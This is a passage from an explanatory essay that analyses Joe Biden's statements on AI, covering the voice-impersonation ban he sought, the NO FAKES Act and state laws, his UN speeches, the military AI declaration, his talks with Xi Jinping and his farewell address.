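Biden may instead have meant any AI imitation made without the speaker's consent. Dubbing studios could comply by having actors sign a contract, and people losing their speech could consent to a copy of their own voice. Satirists would struggle to comply, because few politicians would consent to being mocked. The Supreme Court protected a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell in 1988. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video with a cloned Kamala Harris voice sued. A consent rule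 would therefore need an exception for parody, and courts would have to apply it to clips shared without any sign that they are jokes.

Biden probably did not mean a ban on all synthetic voices, since "impersonation" implies a particular person. Such a ban would be simpler but much harsher. It would end AI dubbing and stop people who depend on the technology from speaking with it. In July 2024 Representative Jennifer Wexton, whose speech a neurological disease had badly damaged, used an AI copy of her earlier voice to address the House, in the chamber where Biden had made his request. A total ban would have prevented this. ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the fake Biden voice, also made the copy of Wexton's. That September the FCC (2024) proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices, and included protections for people with disabilities who use AI on the telephone.

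A broad consent rule is attractive mainly because nobody would have to prove what the imitator intended. Under a law based on intent, an imitator could claim good motives, as Kramer did when he called his robocall his "one good deed this year". A consent rule would also help performers who lose work to a copy of their voice even when no listener is fooled. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argues that artists, students and everyone else deserve protection from digital impersonation, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

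Opponents worry that websites would remove lawful content to avoid being sued. A company facing large penalties has good reason to take down a lawful parody rather than defend it in court. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill Blackburn supports would add a layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms.

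For the harms Biden described, the opponents have the better argument. Phone scams happen in private calls that no website can take down, and a criminal who ignores the law on fraud will ignore a consent rule too. The rule would mostly burden people who publish openly. Performers have a stronger claim to a broad rule, but Biden did not mention them in either speech.

### What Congress and the states did

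Congress did not enact the ban Biden asked for, and as of early December 2026 no federal law generally prohibited AI voice impersonation. The closest bill is the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal property right in their voice and likeness. Senators had published a draft in October 2023, before Biden made his request. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the current version on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*).

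Under the bill, online platforms would have to remove AI deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explains. Platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for imitations, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). This is close to the consent reading of Biden's request. The bill would help a singer whose voice is imitated more than a grandparent targeted by a voice-cloning scam. The person whose voice a scammer copied could sue, but would first have to find the scammer.

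Two House bills deal more directly with telephone calls, though neither would ban imitation. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes H.R. 1027, which would require robocallers to disclose that they are using AI to imitate a human and would raise some fines. H.R. 334 would provide for standards for systems that transmit AI-generated messages.

The main law on deepfakes that Congress has passed since Biden's request is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover phone calls that imitate someone's voice.

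States moved faster than Congress. Two weeks after Biden's address, Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice from unauthorized imitation, including by AI. Later in 2024, New Hampshire made it a crime to use deepfakes to harm someone's finances or reputation. Many states also regulate deepfakes in political campaigns. In 2025 House Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. When Trump and his allies renewed the effort late that year, attorneys general from 36 states, including New Hampshire, wrote to Congress to oppose it.

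## What did Biden ask of other governments, and what did he say on leaving office?

Biden spoke about AI in two speeches to the United Nations General Assembly. The first, on September 19, 2023, came six weeks before he signed his executive order. It was mostly about Ukraine, development and climate change, and his remarks on AI were about 120 words long. In his last address there, on September 24, 2024, they were about 340 words long, and AI was the final policy subject before his closing remarks. He was franker the second time about how little governments had done. He did not ask them to agree to a particular rule in either speech.

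### September 2023: "not the other way around"

In 2023 Biden told the UN General Assembly that technologies such as AI held "both enormous potential and enormous peril". He had used almost the same phrase with company heads that May. He wanted the technologies used as "tools of opportunity, not as weapons of oppression". He said the United States was working with other countries to make AI safe before release, and to ensure that "we govern this technology, not the other way around, having it govern us". He also promised to work through the UN and directly with other leaders, "including our competitors", which in AI mainly meant China.

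Biden's line about AI governing people could refer to loss of control. Three months earlier, beside Sunak, he had talked about machines that think for themselves, so he knew the idea. He also spelled out what "the other way around" would be, when he could have left the phrase as rhetoric. He was speaking for himself, whereas at the Air Force Academy he had attributed the fear to scientists.

The rest of the passage suggests that he was speaking figuratively. People use tools to oppress other people, and Biden's remedy was the one he had recommended for every AI danger since April, which was to make systems safe before releasing them. When he said in October that the country had to govern AI, he meant that it had to regulate it. He also liked the phrase "not the other way around". A year later, in the same hall, he told his fellow leaders they were there "to serve the people, not the other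 way around". In the 2023 speech he again reserved the words "existential threat" for climate change.

Biden probably meant that governments should set the rules for AI instead of adjusting to whatever companies released, as he complained they had done with social media. His wording could also be read as a warning to the Assembly about machines escaping human control, but it is weak evidence that he meant that.

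### September 2024: two questions

Biden opened the 2024 passage with his prediction about the pace of technological change. He said AI would alter "our ways of life, our ways of work, and our ways of war" and could bring scientific progress at a speed never seen before. Among its "profound risks" he named deepfakes, disinformation, novel pathogens and bioweapons. These overlap, since deepfakes are one means of spreading disinformation and a novel pathogen could be a bioweapon. They are also mainly harms that people would do with AI. Biden didn't mention losing control of AI itself, nor had he when he signed the order.

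He next cited two diplomatic achievements, a General Assembly resolution and a declaration on responsible use, but called them "just the tip of the iceberg" of the work ahead. He said that nothing was certain about how AI would develop or how people would use it, and that "No one knows all the answers," though he had sounded much surer in the East Room eleven months earlier.

Biden then asked the other leaders two questions. The first was how they would govern AI "as an international community". He said that countries and companies were racing toward "uncertain frontiers", and that the effort to make AI safe had to be just as urgent. He wanted rich and poor countries to share the benefits fairly. He also said that as AI grew more powerful, it had to grow more responsive to "our collective needs and values". This was the closest the speech came to what researchers call alignment, the problem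 of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

His other question was whether AI would support or undermine the principle that human life has value and all humans deserve dignity. Here he was worried about governments, and he said AI should "uplift and empower everyday people," not give dictators "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. This expanded on his mention of "weapons of oppression" in 2023.

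He concluded that there "may well be no greater test of our leadership" than how they dealt with AI, a stronger judgment than anything he had told the Assembly in 2023. Roll Call's *Biden warns about AI's 'risks,' forces of 'retreat' in final UN address* described the AI warnings as perhaps the most surprising in the speech, though they were familiar by then. His conclusion did not necessarily rank AI as a greater danger than climate change, since leaders can also fail a test by wasting an opportunity. In January 2025 he still called climate change the "single greatest existential threat to humanity".

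Biden did not say how to meet this test, and he proposed no treaty, international agency or limit on the systems companies could build. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had said he was favorable to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Five days before Biden spoke, Guterres's expert advisers had recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for poorer countries. Two days before the speech, member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised the panel and the dialogue. The United States had joined the consensus on the compact, but Biden didn't mention it.

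Part of this is easy to excuse, because Biden had four months left in office, could not commit his successor, and would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. But he could easily have endorsed a panel that his own government had accepted that Sunday, and doing so would have partly answered his first question.

### The resolution and the military declaration

Biden said that "we achieved the first-ever General Assembly resolution on AI" to begin developing "global rules of the road". The Assembly adopted this American-drafted resolution without a vote on March 21, 2024. More than 120 countries, China among them, co-sponsored it. In it, the Assembly encouraged governments to

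- develop their own rules for safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- promote testing of systems before and after deployment;
- support tools that help people identify AI-generated content;
- help developing countries get access to the technology.

In its firmest passage, the Assembly called on states and others not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The text covers only non-military AI.

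The resolution is not binding. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, and the resolution created no body to check whether governments follow them. A government that uses AI to track dissidents could vote for it and continue doing so. Biden's "start developing" was therefore a fair description, as long as his listeners understood that the work was only beginning. "First-ever" is true only of resolutions about AI in general, because the Assembly had passed one on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, before the March text.

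Biden described the other achievement as a declaration on "the Responsible Use of AI, joined by 60 countries in this chamber". Its full name is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By leaving out "military", he made it sound like a general agreement on AI.

The governments that endorsed it said they would keep their military AI within international law, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and train the people who operate the systems. They also said they would test systems throughout their working lives and have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Biden didn't describe this last measure, which addresses a kind of loss of control and was more specific than anything he said on the subject at the UN.

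His figure was slightly high. The State Department's list from late November 2024, two months after the speech, has 58 countries, including the United States. He may have been rounding, or he or his staff may have confused the declaration with a "blueprint for action" on military AI that about 60 countries had endorsed in Seoul two weeks before the speech. More importantly, neither China nor Russia had endorsed the declaration, and it has no legal force or system of inspection.

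### Talks with Xi Jinping

Biden acted on the phrase "including our competitors" two months after he used it, when he met Xi Jinping, China's president, in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. According to the only sentence on AI risk in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through talks between their governments. Biden told reporters afterwards that experts from both sides would meet to work out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable".

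Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this "a modest deliverable" in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). He noted that neither side had explained what form the talks would take. The Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one, listing AI with subjects such as counter-narcotics on which the governments should cooperate through new or existing channels. Sheehan still favored talks, and advised Washington to begin by learning how China regulated AI and exchanging good practices, because domestic rules would affect how AI systems were built more than any international agreement would. He counted Biden's executive order among the "hard constraints" on developers, but Trump revoked it fourteen months later.

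Others thought the talks were a mistake. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, had been calling Biden's wider diplomacy with Beijing "zombie engagement". The argument against AI talks, based on distrust of China, is that it would use them to learn about American systems and to bargain over the export controls that kept it from buying advanced AI chips. It might also agree to limits that nobody could verify, while its military carried on as before.

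The one round of talks that followed, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024, partly supports this. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, so they did try to bring the chip controls into the talks. But Biden did not trade the controls away, and his administration tightened them again that December. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before he left office. Biden did not mention the talks in his UN speech that September, although he praised the cooperation with China on synthetic drugs that came out of the same summit.

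Biden got a clearer result at his last meeting as president with Xi, in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account included the same point. Xi's agreement was new. The United States had already adopted this policy for its own arsenal in 2022. It had also put a similar principle into its first draft of the military declaration in February 2023, but dropped it before asking other countries to endorse the text.

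The statement is short and does not cover AI in the early-warning systems used to detect an attack. A president who acted on a false alarm from such a system would still have made the decision himself. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance. Even so, a public commitment by both presidents gives officers and diplomats something to cite if anyone proposes automating a launch. It was also the only specific limit on AI that Biden obtained from a rival power.

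### How Washington and the UN have answered since

The United Nations has answered Biden's question about common governance with research and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the dialogue promised in the compact. The panel's forty experts write reports on the opportunities and risks of AI, and governments meet to discuss them. The first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel may not tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military AI. Diplomats now have a shared account of the evidence, which they lacked in 2024, but no one has gained power over a dangerous system.

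The United States had raised the question of how to govern AI internationally under Biden, but it turned against the idea under Trump. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the UN General Assembly voted on the members of its AI panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The same month, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

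Trump made one proposal that went beyond Biden's. Biden had warned the UN General Assembly about bioweapons but proposed no response. In September 2025, Trump told the Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the existing ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. He gave few details, and using AI to enforce the ban would not necessarily stop an AI model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

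By September 2026 Trump had conceded that AI needed some regulation, but he offered no specifics and blamed "negative forces" for warnings about the technology, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On September 22, almost exactly two years after Biden's question, he rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the United States would keep racing to lead the world in it, according to Datoc's *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (2026). AFP's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026) describes officials and analysts who expected either American or Chinese AI to shape the world. Biden also wanted America to win that contest, but unlike Trump, he thought the rivals needed some common rules while they competed.

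### The farewell

In his last speeches as president, Biden put more weight on competition over AI. At the State Department on January 13, 2025, he named AI and climate change as the two areas where he wanted Trump to continue his work. Khalid found this choice somewhat surprising (*Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list*, 2025). Biden said AI could reshape "entire societies", that the United States had to stay in the lead, and that it must not "offshore" AI as it had once done with computer chips.

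That same day his administration announced a rule capping exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners. In New York he had said that everyone should share the benefits of AI, but governments without an exemption had reason to doubt that this sharing would include the means to build AI themselves. Supporters of the rule could answer that chips sold widely would end up in China, and that the caps left room for ordinary commercial use. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

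Biden gave his farewell address from the Oval Office two days after the State Department speech. In the text published as *'I Want to Warn the Country'* (Biden, 2025), he called AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time". He said nothing offered greater possibilities and risks for the economy, security, society and "for humanity". He said it might help end cancer, but without safeguards it could threaten Americans' rights, privacy, work, way of life and national defense. He also said that in the age of AI it was "more important than ever that the people must govern", and that America, rather than China, had to lead the technology's development. The remark about the people governing fits the milder reading of his 2023 line at the UN, because by 2025 he was plainly using "govern" to talk about democracy.

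Just before the passage on AI, Biden warned about a "tech-industrial complex", adapting President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 farewell warning about a "military-industrial complex", meaning the political influence of the armed forces and their suppliers. Biden was concerned about the concentration of technology, power and wealth. He cited misinformation, a weakening press and social media companies giving up fact-checking, as Meta had announced eight days earlier that it would do in the United States. He then turned to AI with the word "Meanwhile", without saying that AI companies belonged to the complex.

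*Biden uses farewell address to warn an ultra-wealthy 'oligarchy'* (Miller, Megerian and Long, 2025) places the speech in the context of technology executives moving to Trump's side. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had all joined Biden's voluntary commitments in July 2023, had each given or promised $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Altman had personally promised the same amount. In 2023 Biden had relied on these companies to restrain themselves and praised them for agreeing to do so. In his farewell address, he described the power of large technology firms as a danger to the country, though he named none of them and proposed no new limits on AI companies.

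The address appears to be Biden's last substantial public statement on AI. His presidential memoir, *Promise Me, America*, came out in November 2026. *Joe Biden's White House memoir is an unapologetic defense of four years* (Barrow, 2026) highlights what he wrote about the 2024 election, Harris, Israel, Afghanistan and his record in Congress, but nothing on AI. However, a short news story could easily leave out a few pages of a 480-page book.
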